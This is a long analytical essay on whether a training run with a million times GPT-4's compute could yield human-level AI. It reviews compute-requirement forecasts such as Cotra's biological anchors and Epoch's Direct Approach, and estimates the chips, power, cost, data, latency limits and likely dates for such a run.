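- **A human lifetime.** A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years gets through about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raises this a thousandfold, partly because models learn so much less efficiently than people. GPT-3 read the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for 10,000 lifetimes. She then raises the median again, to 10²⁸, because companies could already afford runs near the low end and had not produced anything transformative.
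- **The genome.** The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so this hypothesis gives the model 750 million parameters and makes each data point last between one and 32 years. The median is 3 × 10³³.
- **Evolution.** For most of the history of animals with neurons, the typical ancestor was probably tiny. Cotra assumes 10²¹ creatures alive at a time, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm (about 10⁴ FLOP per second), for 10¹⁶ seconds. That makes 10⁴¹.

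She is skeptical of all three. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so if the genome determined how much compute learning takes, training a model that picks up new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only around $2 million. Nobody had managed to build one at that price. The evolution figure covers only what happens inside nervous systems. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, though engineers could take shortcuts that nature couldn't.

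The table gives her medians, the weights that Epoch AI reports for them, and the position of a million-fold run relative to each.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight | A run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2,000 times larger |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 15% | twice as large |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 150 times too small |
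| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 1,500 times too small |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 20% | 5 million times too small |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 5 billion times too small |
| More than any of these | – | 10% | too small |

Hypotheses with medians below the million-fold run's 2 × 10³¹ FLOP have 20% of the weight. If the weights are added from the top, the total reaches half in the medium-horizon hypothesis. So on Cotra's numbers, the run would probably not be enough with 2020 algorithms. The short-horizon result is close, and Epoch's summary gives that hypothesis a median of 10³² rather than 10³¹, in which case the run would use a fifth of the median compute instead of twice as much.

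### Does the brain's computation matter?

One objection is that the brain is the wrong guide. Aircraft designers didn't need to know how much energy a bird uses, and AI researchers may find a method whose compute needs are unrelated to the brain's. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued along these lines against Cotra, saying that he distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to make the calculation obsolete.

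Even if the brain is the right guide, nobody knows how much it computes. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take To Match The Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 review of the neuroscience, supports a range of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹. In Cotra's neural-network calculation, multiplying the brain's computation by ten multiplies training compute by about 100, because a bigger model takes more compute to run and also needs more data. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP per second, the short-horizon requirement would fall from 10³¹ to about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2026. If it performs 10²⁰, the requirement would rise to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

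*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses the brain only to estimate how big a model must be to match anything a person can do in one second, assuming that longer reasoning is a chain of such steps. Its upper bound is 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters, though most tasks would probably need far fewer. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a million-fold run (2 × 10³¹ FLOP) would train a model of about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, a little above the middle of that range on a log scale. This makes human-level performance on short tasks look plausible, but it doesn't show that a model could learn to link a month's worth of one-second steps into a finished piece of work.

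### How better algorithms move the target

A laboratory that performs 2 × 10³¹ FLOP will be using better algorithms than those of 2020. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit. If the run took place in 2032, twelve years of progress at that rate would make it equivalent to between 3 × 10³² and 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is still below the genome median, so the run would not reach the median of any further hypothesis in the table.

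Later estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are much higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that put it at about three- to fourfold a year. Twelve years at threefold a year is a gain of about 530,000-fold, which would make the same run equivalent to 10³⁷ FLOP. The run would then also pass the genome and medium-horizon medians. The hypotheses with medians below it would have 60% of Cotra's weight rather than 20%, so changing only the assumed rate moves the run from probably too small to probably large enough.

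The conversion also gives a rough test of the low estimates. If algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 100 times the median of the lifetime estimate. The newest models still fail Epoch AI's tests of office work. AI could transform the world despite failing these tests, and some people would say that a transformation has begun, but if the lifetime estimate were right, today's models should be doing considerably better. The short-horizon estimate of 10³¹ FLOP can't be tested this way yet because training runs haven't reached it.

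### What six years did to the forecast

Cotra combined her compute requirement with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed her dispute with Yudkowsky in *Biological Anchors* and returned to it in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks her method held up remarkably well but her date is no longer plausible.

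He traces the error mostly to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, using a 2025 report card by John Crox that drew on data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's figures put the actual growth at 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and the price of compute. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch's estimate is 200%. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

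Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. She relied mainly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers could not optimize for it directly. Alexander's explanation is that image recognition was by then an easy problem with few improvements left to find, while problems at the frontier still had many.

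Alexander is right that most of the forecast's error came from its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. But nobody can check an estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI until somebody has trained one, so he is more generous than the evidence allows when he writes that the anchors match how far AI has come and how far it subjectively seems to have left to go. He also says that the 2030 date from Crox's corrected version of a later model fits the current mood, but that mood is not an independent measurement.

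Alexander also uses METR's time horizons to dismiss the short-horizon hypothesis, arguing that AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is moving through those that take hours. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is a different quantity, the amount of experience in one training example. A model trained mostly to predict the next token, with a horizon of about a second, can end up doing tasks that take people hours, and this has more or less happened. If anything, that supports the short-horizon hypothesis, whose compute requirement a million-fold run comes closest to meeting.

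Some criticisms of Cotra's model held up better than others. Alexander finds that the new approach Yudkowsky expected hasn't arrived, although Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the model mostly repackaged an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but a point made almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper, turned out to be the better criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used fixed values for quantities she should have treated as uncertain, which made early dates look less likely than they were.

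### Davidson and partial automation

Cotra's calculation has a single endpoint. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* for Open Philanthropy starts with a similar training requirement and examines what happens before AI reaches it. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, including those within physical jobs, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of this work and AI that could automate all of it.

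A model trained with a million times GPT-4's compute could fall short of automating all cognitive work and still change a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that automating all of it takes 10³⁴ FLOP, automating 20% takes 10³⁰, and the share rises by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in between. A million-fold run, at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, could then automate about 46% of cognitive work with one five-hundredth of the compute needed to automate all of it.

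Partial automation also speeds up AI research, which brings human-level AI sooner. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The steady rise in the illustration is only a guess. If most jobs depend on a few skills that AI acquires last, the share of work it can take over could stay low until shortly before it reaches human level.

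### Twelve orders of magnitude at once

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, asked readers of his 2021 essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* to imagine that AI researchers suddenly had a trillion times more compute but only the algorithms of 2020. He described five projects they might try, including an enormous game-playing agent, a much larger GPT with many copies working together, and a simulation of evolution. He thought at least one of them would very likely be transformative.

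In this exercise, a skeptic has to name what would still be missing. Twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3 is about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, and it is hard to rule out that this much computation could produce something transformative. But the projects are sketches, and compute alone would not supply the training data or the years of debugging. The evolution project would also need large shortcuts, since Cotra's figure for evolution is about 300,000 times higher.

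Kokotajlo also argued that anyone who thinks twelve orders of magnitude more compute than 2020's models used would be enough should take smaller increases seriously too. A run with a million times GPT-4's compute would be 7.8 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If a reader gives an 80% chance that twelve would be enough and spreads it evenly over the twelve, the chance that 7.8 would be enough is 52%. The largest runs of 2026 have already covered the first 3.6. If they fell short, as most people would say they did, the chance drops to about 37%.

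This comparison assumes that algorithms stay at their 2020 level, as Kokotajlo did. If algorithmic efficiency instead tripled every year until 2032, a run with a million times GPT-4's compute would be equivalent to one with about 13.5 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, more than the increase Kokotajlo imagined. At Cotra's slower rate of progress, the figure would be between 9 and 9.6 orders of magnitude.

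### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 "Direct Approach" tries to estimate the compute needed without relying on biology. It assumes that if nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model can probably do a scientist's reasoning. The method converts a model's loss into how much text a judge would need to read to tell the model's writing from the scientist's.

The reducible loss, which is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds its floor, determines how many tokens an ideal judge needs to tell the model's text from human writing. The judge knows both the true probability of each next token in human writing and the probability the model gives it, so each token provides some evidence about who wrote the text. On human writing, the average evidence per token, measured as a natural logarithm of the odds, equals the reducible loss. Reaching odds of ten to one takes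 about 2.3 units of evidence, so the number of tokens required is about 2.3 divided by the reducible loss. That number grows without limit as the loss approaches its floor.

Human judges need more tokens than the ideal judge, and Epoch's staff guessed in an internal poll that they need about 53 times as many. The table applies this factor to losses from the Chinchilla formula, with 20 training tokens per parameter.

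| Run | Reducible loss | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Tokens a human judge needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.15 | 16 | 840 |
| Largest of 2026 | 0.08 | 30 | 1,600 |
| Million-fold run | 0.019 | 120 | 6,500 |

An average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, so on these assumptions a judge would have to read slightly more than one paper's worth of text to be fairly confident that a model trained with a million times GPT-4's compute had written it.

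Epoch sets a somewhat higher threshold. It estimates that AI becomes transformative at a length of between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000. Using the middle value in the same formula, with the most efficient split between parameters and data, gives a requirement of about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 1,000 times as much as a run with a million times GPT-4's compute would provide.

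Epoch describes its result as a soft upper bound. Imitating people token by token is one way to automate reasoning, and there may be cheaper ones. A model could be an excellent chemist while remaining easy to recognize from its punctuation, and the method would count the punctuation against it. To allow for this, Epoch takes the number of orders of magnitude by which each estimate exceeds 10²⁵ and multiplies it by five-sevenths. That brings 2 × 10³⁴ down to about 4 × 10³¹, only twice the size of a million-fold run. (Epoch separately gives low estimates less weight, because runs of about 10²⁵ had not produced transformative AI.)

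The factor of five-sevenths is a judgment, as is nearly everything else in the estimate. Epoch calls the factor of 53 perhaps the most subjective of its inputs. The choice of text length affects the result even more. The unadjusted requirement is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 2,000 tokens, which is within a few multiples of what laboratories have already used for a training run, and about 9 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at 222,000 tokens. The Chinchilla formula also describes internet text rather than scientific text.

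A deeper objection is that convincing text may not require the skill it seems to show. A judge who sees only a scientific paper can't check whether anyone did the experiments it reports, so a model could pass by inventing plausible results. Epoch would reply that over a long enough text, the reasoning has to hold together as well as the style. That seems right for mathematics, where the whole argument is on the page, but it is less convincing for biology.

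### Robots, experience and running costs

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think forecasting AI from a training requirement leaves out most of what has to happen. They estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten steps, give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones succeed, and multiply the probabilities. The technical steps include inventing the algorithms (60%), finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), running it for less than $25 an hour (16%), and building cheap, capable robots (60%). The other steps are producing the chips and power and avoiding disruption by regulation, war, pandemics and economic depression.

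The step about learning is the strongest reason to doubt that 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would be enough by itself. People acquire many skills over years, by acting, waiting to see what happens and trying again. More chips don't make a clinical trial finish sooner or a customer decide faster. Unless developers find a way to simulate such experience or collect it in parallel, a laboratory could have all the compute in Cotra's table but lack suitable experience to train a model on. Similarly, a model that could plan a roof repair would still need a robot to carry it out.

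The 16% estimate for running costs is less persuasive because it depends on the very high estimate of brain computation. Davidson noted that a chip doing about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second rented for $1 an hour. At that price, matching a brain of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would cost $1 million an hour. But the 4 × 10¹⁴-parameter model from a million-fold run would need only about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text at a human speed of 500 tokens a minute, which would cost roughly $70 an hour. Ordinary price falls could bring that below the $25 limit, so cost would probably not prevent the model's use if it could do the work.

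Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but reply that each of theirs is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. That is the right method, but slightly pessimistic estimates still compound. Raising each probability by a fifth of its value, up to a maximum of 100%, would give about 1.9%, more than four times their figure. Their target is also far more demanding than Cotra's or Davidson's, because it requires AI to do physical work such as bricklaying as well as every desk job.

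### Where a million-fold run falls

Two of these methods have nearly the same midpoint. Cotra assigns half her probability to hypotheses at or below the medium-horizon one, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and Epoch's middle values give 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP before adjustment. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because each method's plausible range covers about thirteen orders of magnitude, and the Epoch researchers who chose that method's inputs by poll knew Cotra's work well.

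Still, both midpoints are only 1,000 to 1,500 times larger than a run with a million times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, seven years of progress would more than close that gap. Counting that progress from 2020 for Cotra's figure and from 2023 for Epoch's, a run of this size in the early 2030s would pass both. Anyone confident that such a run could not produce human-level AI therefore needs a reason from outside these calculations, such as slower algorithmic progress or a lack of suitable experience to train on.

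The estimates don't justify confidence that a million times GPT-4's compute would be enough for human-level AI, just as they don't justify confidence that it would fall short. By construction, each leaves a large chance that the requirement is above its midpoint, and none of the methods accounts for the supply of data, the time that real-world feedback takes, or robots. They also treat human-level ability as one threshold, although models already outperform most people at mathematics while failing at ordinary office work.

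If a model trained with 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2032 still could not do most cognitive work, even though algorithms had improved threefold every year, the hypotheses to which Cotra gives a combined 60% weight would lose much of their support. The most likely remaining explanations would be that learning needs training examples that each last a year, or that compute had stopped being the main obstacle.

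## What a run of that size would need, and when it could happen

Nobody could have done a single training run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP with the hardware of 2026. It would have needed a few hundred times as many chips as there were. Power and money look like bigger obstacles at today's efficiency, but much smaller ones after another decade of ordinary improvement, so the date of such a run depends mostly on how long companies can keep multiplying their spending.

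### Chips

An H100 running at 40% utilization for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so a million-fold run would take about 6.4 billion H100s for that long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. The run would need about 320 times the number sold.

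Training at lower precision would reduce the number of chips needed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by its speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice its 16-bit speed. A laboratory that trained in 8-bit would need 3.2 billion H100-equivalents for a three-month run, or about 1.1 billion for a nine-month run. Even the lower figure is more than 50 times the total sold by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips would be smaller, since one chip of the 2030s may do the work of many H100s.

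Meta's Hyperion is the largest site in Epoch AI's records of planned data centers, and it should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. Training with a million times GPT-4's compute in 90 days, using 8-bit arithmetic, would take about 870 data centers of that size.

### Power

An H100 draws up to 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling, networking and other hardware, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips use less power for the same amount of computation, and OpenAI's mix of chips at the end of 2025 drew about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a worldwide total of just over 10 gigawatts, or about 700 watts per H100-equivalent, though that figure may leave out some of the overhead.

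The table starts with H100s and applies one improvement after another. The last row assumes that energy efficiency keeps improving 1.28-fold a year, its average rate from 2010 to 2024.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Power for 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| 6.4 billion H100s for 90 days | 11,000 GW |
| OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips | 7,200 GW |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 3,600 GW |
| Nine months instead of three | 1,200 GW |
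| Ten more years of efficiency gains | 100 GW |

The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023. The power in the second row is about 15 times that, which rules out a run at that level. The power in the last row, about 100 GW, is roughly a fifth of US generation and five times the 20 GW or so that all American data centers together averaged in 2024. A company would find 100 GW extremely hard to get, but a country that badly wanted the run could build that much capacity.

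### Money

In September 2024, an H100 rented for about $3.50 an hour. At that price, doing the run in 8-bit arithmetic would cost around $24 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's annual output. Coincidentally, an economic model called GATE estimates the optimal investment in AI today at $25 trillion, a result Epoch AI calls dubious.

The price should fall considerably. Epoch AI finds that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.35-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.47. If that rate held for ten years, a dollar would buy about 20 times as much computation, and the rent would fall to about $1.2 trillion in 2034.

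The upfront cost would be higher than the rent, because somebody has to build the cluster first. By outside estimates, an H100 with its share of the networking and the building costs $45,000 or more, about six times the rent for 90 days. The owner can use the cluster for years, but investors would have to commit the full amount before anyone knew what the model could do.

### Data

Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the run would train a model of about 400 trillion parameters on 8.2 quadrillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the run would need about 6 quadrillion words. Epoch AI puts the unique text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion words and expects it to grow by half by 2030. The run would therefore need about twelve times the text on the web in 2024, or eight times the amount projected for 2030.

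Epoch estimates that images, audio and video might triple the supply. Repeating data also works nearly as well as adding fresh data for the first few passes. Together these would be enough on paper. The 750 trillion words are about a quadrillion tokens, tripling makes three quadrillion, and fewer than three passes gives 8.2 quadrillion. But this calculation includes every page on the web, and laboratories discard most of them. Epoch's range for 2030, after allowing for quality and repetition, is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens.

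Mixtures of experts make the shortage worse, because they seem to learn best from more tokens per active parameter. Some outside estimates use 240 tokens per active parameter for a very sparse model. At that ratio the run would need about 28 quadrillion tokens, which is above the top of Epoch's range. A laboratory could train a larger model on less data and accept some wasted compute, or have models write the extra text. How well model-written text works at this scale is an open question, and it matters more for this run than for any earlier one.

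### Why more chips do not always help

Some of the work in training has to happen in order, however many chips a laboratory owns. Each training step adjusts the parameters using one batch of tokens, and the next step can't start until that adjustment is finished. Within each step, the model's layers also have to run one at a time, because each layer works on the output of the one before. The error then passes back through the layers in reverse order.

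In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a run can get before this waiting stops it. They tested an A100, the chip reportedly used for GPT-4, and found that even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation inside a layer, took about 4.5 microseconds. Sending results between chips adds a similar delay, so they allowed 9 microseconds for each multiplication.

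Their typical values are batches of four million tokens and a model of 100 layers. At that batch size, a million-fold run of 8.2 quadrillion tokens takes about two billion steps. Each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so each step needs 400 multiplications, one after another, which take 3.6 milliseconds. The whole run takes 85 days. Even with unlimited chips, it would only just fit into three months, and nearly all the chips would be idle at any moment.

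Keeping the chips busy takes longer. The laboratory has to cut each batch into small pieces and send them through the layers one behind another, as on an assembly line, and filling and emptying the line uses up time. That cuts the largest possible model to a third of the size. Because compute grows with the square of model size under the 20-to-1 rule, the largest efficient run is nine times smaller:

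T ≤ (1 / 960E) × (b/L × t_train/t_L)²

T is the training compute in multiply-accumulates, each of which is two FLOP. E is the sparsity factor, which is 1 for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. The batch size in tokens is b, L is the number of layers, t_train is the length of the run, and t_L is the 9-microsecond delay. For a dense model and a three-month run, the limit is about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If chips are allowed to sit idle, it rises to about 2 × 10³¹, the size of the million-fold run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that anything beyond about 10³¹ FLOP is infeasible with current methods, though they warn that the estimate could be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

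Chip speed doesn't appear in the formula, so faster arithmetic doesn't raise the limit. The limit grows with the square of the quantity in brackets, so raising it from 3 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ takes only a 2.6-fold increase in that quantity. A nine-month run would be enough on its own, as would a delay of 3.5 microseconds instead of 9, or batches of ten million tokens.

Batches are the most uncertain of these. A batch is the sample of training data used to work out each adjustment to the parameters. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, a larger sample improves the adjustment little. Theory suggests that the critical size grows with the sixth root of training compute. The number of layers has tended to grow at about the same pace, so the paper treats the ratio of batch size to layers (b/L) as fixed. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found faster growth, closer to the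 cube root. If they are right, the limit lies far beyond a million-fold run. Wider models with fewer layers would help too, but there is little published research on how much performance they would lose.

Another bottleneck, communication between chips, appears at smaller scales. When a laboratory divides the same work among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every byte it sends or receives. The next table shows the point at which utilization falls below 80% of a single chip's in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of three-month runs of dense models. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between chips in the same server.

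| Setup | Efficient scaling ends at |
| --- | --- |
| H100s with an ordinary network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| H100s with an ordinary network, DeepSeek's rule for batches | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

An efficient million-fold run in three months therefore needs either both hardware improvements or much larger batches. The authors think the tenfold cut in delays is about the most that can be achieved without a very different technology, and they call the assumption about batches "rather optimistic". Laboratories have several years to work on both, and a longer run would make the requirement easier to meet. Latency looks like a serious engineering problem at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but an easier one to solve than the cost.

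### Epoch AI's 2030 study, two years on

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers chose to pay for it. It examined four constraints, assuming runs would last two to nine months and that one company could obtain only 10 to 40% of the available chips and distributed power.

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | A run of 2 × 10³¹ would be |
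| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | about 70 times above the top |
| Power across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 10 times above the top |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 4 times above the top |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | within the range |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | within the range |

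Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would most likely be the first limit, followed by chips. A run with a million times GPT-4's compute would be a hundred times larger. Power and chip supply rule it out for 2030, but both can be expanded with money and time.

A run spread across the country also needs links between its data centers. Epoch expected these links to support between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, so a million-fold run would only just fit within the range.

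Power for AI has grown faster than the study assumed. The study expected American data centers to have about 30 GW for AI in 2030, of which the best-supplied company might use 8 GW for one run. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 GW each by the end of that year, and OpenAI itself expected to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Those totals include the chips that serve customers, but the two companies could together have more than a third of the 30 GW four years early.

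Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Reaching the 3.7 million planned for Hyperion by January 2028 would require doubling about every eight months, so growth would slow only slightly if builders keep to their published plans.

Growth in chip sales has slowed more. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. By contrast, Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

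If yearly sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold, there would be enough for Epoch's 2030 forecast. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were sold that year. At that rate of sales growth, the stock would pass 850 million by the end of 2029. Epoch's central estimate was that one training run in 2030 could use 100 million, or about an eighth of that.

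The same projection gives a rough date for the million-fold run, which needs 3.2 billion H100-equivalents for 90 days. Cumulative sales would pass that number in spring 2031, but no single laboratory will have all of those chips. The largest run of 2026 probably used the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, or 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. A laboratory with a 1% share would have enough in 2036, and one with 10% would have enough at the end of 2033.

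### Arrival dates

Extrapolating training compute directly gives similar answers. A million-fold run would need about 15,000 times the 2026 figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column of the table shows the $24 trillion rent at 2024 prices, divided by 1.35 for each year after 2024.

| Growth in the largest run | Basis | Date | Rent for the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× a year | Trend since 2020 | 2032 | $2.2 trillion |
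| 4× a year | Growth of OpenAI's total compute | 2033 | $1.6 trillion |
| 3× a year | Growth of the world's chip stock in 2025 | 2035 | $0.9 trillion |
| 2.5× a year | Growth of chip sales | 2036–37 | $0.6 trillion |
| 2.8× a year to 2031, then 1.4× | Funding stops growing | mid-2040s | $30–60 billion |

These dates are for raw compute, and effective compute would get there sooner.

The last row starts from an outside projection based on planned power and chips. It assumes a leading laboratory devotes about 1 GW to pretraining its largest model of 2027, 3 GW for 2028 and 11 GW for 2031, and multiplies these figures by the speed of the chips likely to be installed by then. The result for 2031 is 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to what Epoch thought feasible for 2030. A million-fold run would need 90 times that much compute.

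If companies then kept spending the same amount each year, the largest run would grow only as fast as computation got cheaper. At a 1.4-fold yearly improvement, a 90-fold increase would take a little over 13 years, putting the run in 2044. Epoch AI's measured rate of 1.35 would put it in 2046, and its confidence interval gives a range of 2043 to 2051. Raising spending by 10% a year would bring the date forward to about 2041. But flat spending might slow the fall in prices, because growing chip sales pay for much of the research that makes chips cheaper.

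### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer runs, but there is a limit to how long a run is worth making. A laboratory that starts a run earlier gets more months of computation but commits itself to older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or about fourfold combined. Starting a month earlier is worthwhile only if it increases computation by a larger percentage than waiting a month would improve the chips and algorithms. If combined progress is a factor of g per year, the best run length is 1/ln(g) years, which for g = 4.05 is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

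Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach this length around May 2027, though the confidence interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Once they stop growing, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and analysis, expected even slower growth, of between 2.5- and threefold a year. She said on Epoch AI's podcast in 2025 that she thought laboratories would settle on runs of three to six months because they want products out quickly. Laboratories can postpone the slowdown once, by using whole clusters for a single run.

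Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, for different sizes of investment in compute:

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
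| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch thinks investors won't risk a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they can't know what it will earn. It expects them to expand in smaller steps and wait for the returns from each before deciding on the next, so longer lead times delay every decision. Extrapolating from OpenAI's 2025 spending gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or about 2035 with lead times included.

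So far, spending has not slowed the way this argument predicts. The argument started from OpenAI's stock of compute, measured in dollars, growing 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But one year is a weak test, because lead times affect decisions years before they affect output. A million-fold run in 2032 would almost certainly need new chip factories, and if those take four to five years, investors would have to commit to them in 2027 or 2028. No company has announced anything on that scale.

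The strongest reason to doubt the early dates is how much money they would require. Companies will spend nearly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centers in 2026, according to Epoch AI, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. If total spending grew at that rate, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030 and $40 trillion in 2033. Even the cautious-sounding assumption of 2.5-fold growth in chip sales depends on spending continuing to grow at close to that rate.

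The leading laboratories can for a time grow faster than the world's supply of AI computing power by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch, the two start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry, and continued fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year. Epoch doesn't think that is possible unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

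### What would keep growth fast

AI might speed up the economy, or at least earn enough to pay for its own expansion. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. No company of that size has ever grown so fast. Epoch AI thinks the pace is almost certainly unsustainable, but even if revenue only doubled each year for a few more years, the leading laboratories' combined revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

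That would comfortably support a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, but not the million-fold run of 2032. Renting the cluster for that run would cost $2.2 trillion, and buying it would cost several times more. To justify that spending, AI companies would have to earn a noticeable share of what workers worldwide are now paid.

Builders may also get faster. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, when such projects usually take one to two years. Epoch AI lists other ways to save time: companies can apply for permits before they have funding, governments can pay for a crash program, AI can improve designs, and robots can do some of the building. It still expects a slowdown, but says each tenfold increase might add only four months, rather than its typical figure of eight. Robots matter most for the later dates, since chip factories and power stations take the longest to build.

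Most of these possibilities depend on AI that is already very capable. A laboratory could raise trillions of dollars for a run in 2032 or 2033 only if models trained with perhaps 10²⁹ or 10³⁰ FLOP had already shown they could do a large share of valuable work. In that case, the economic transformation would begin before the run itself. If those models disappoint, investors will stop increasing their spending, and a run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP probably won't happen until the 2040s, when falling prices make it affordable.

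## Whether raw compute is the right measure

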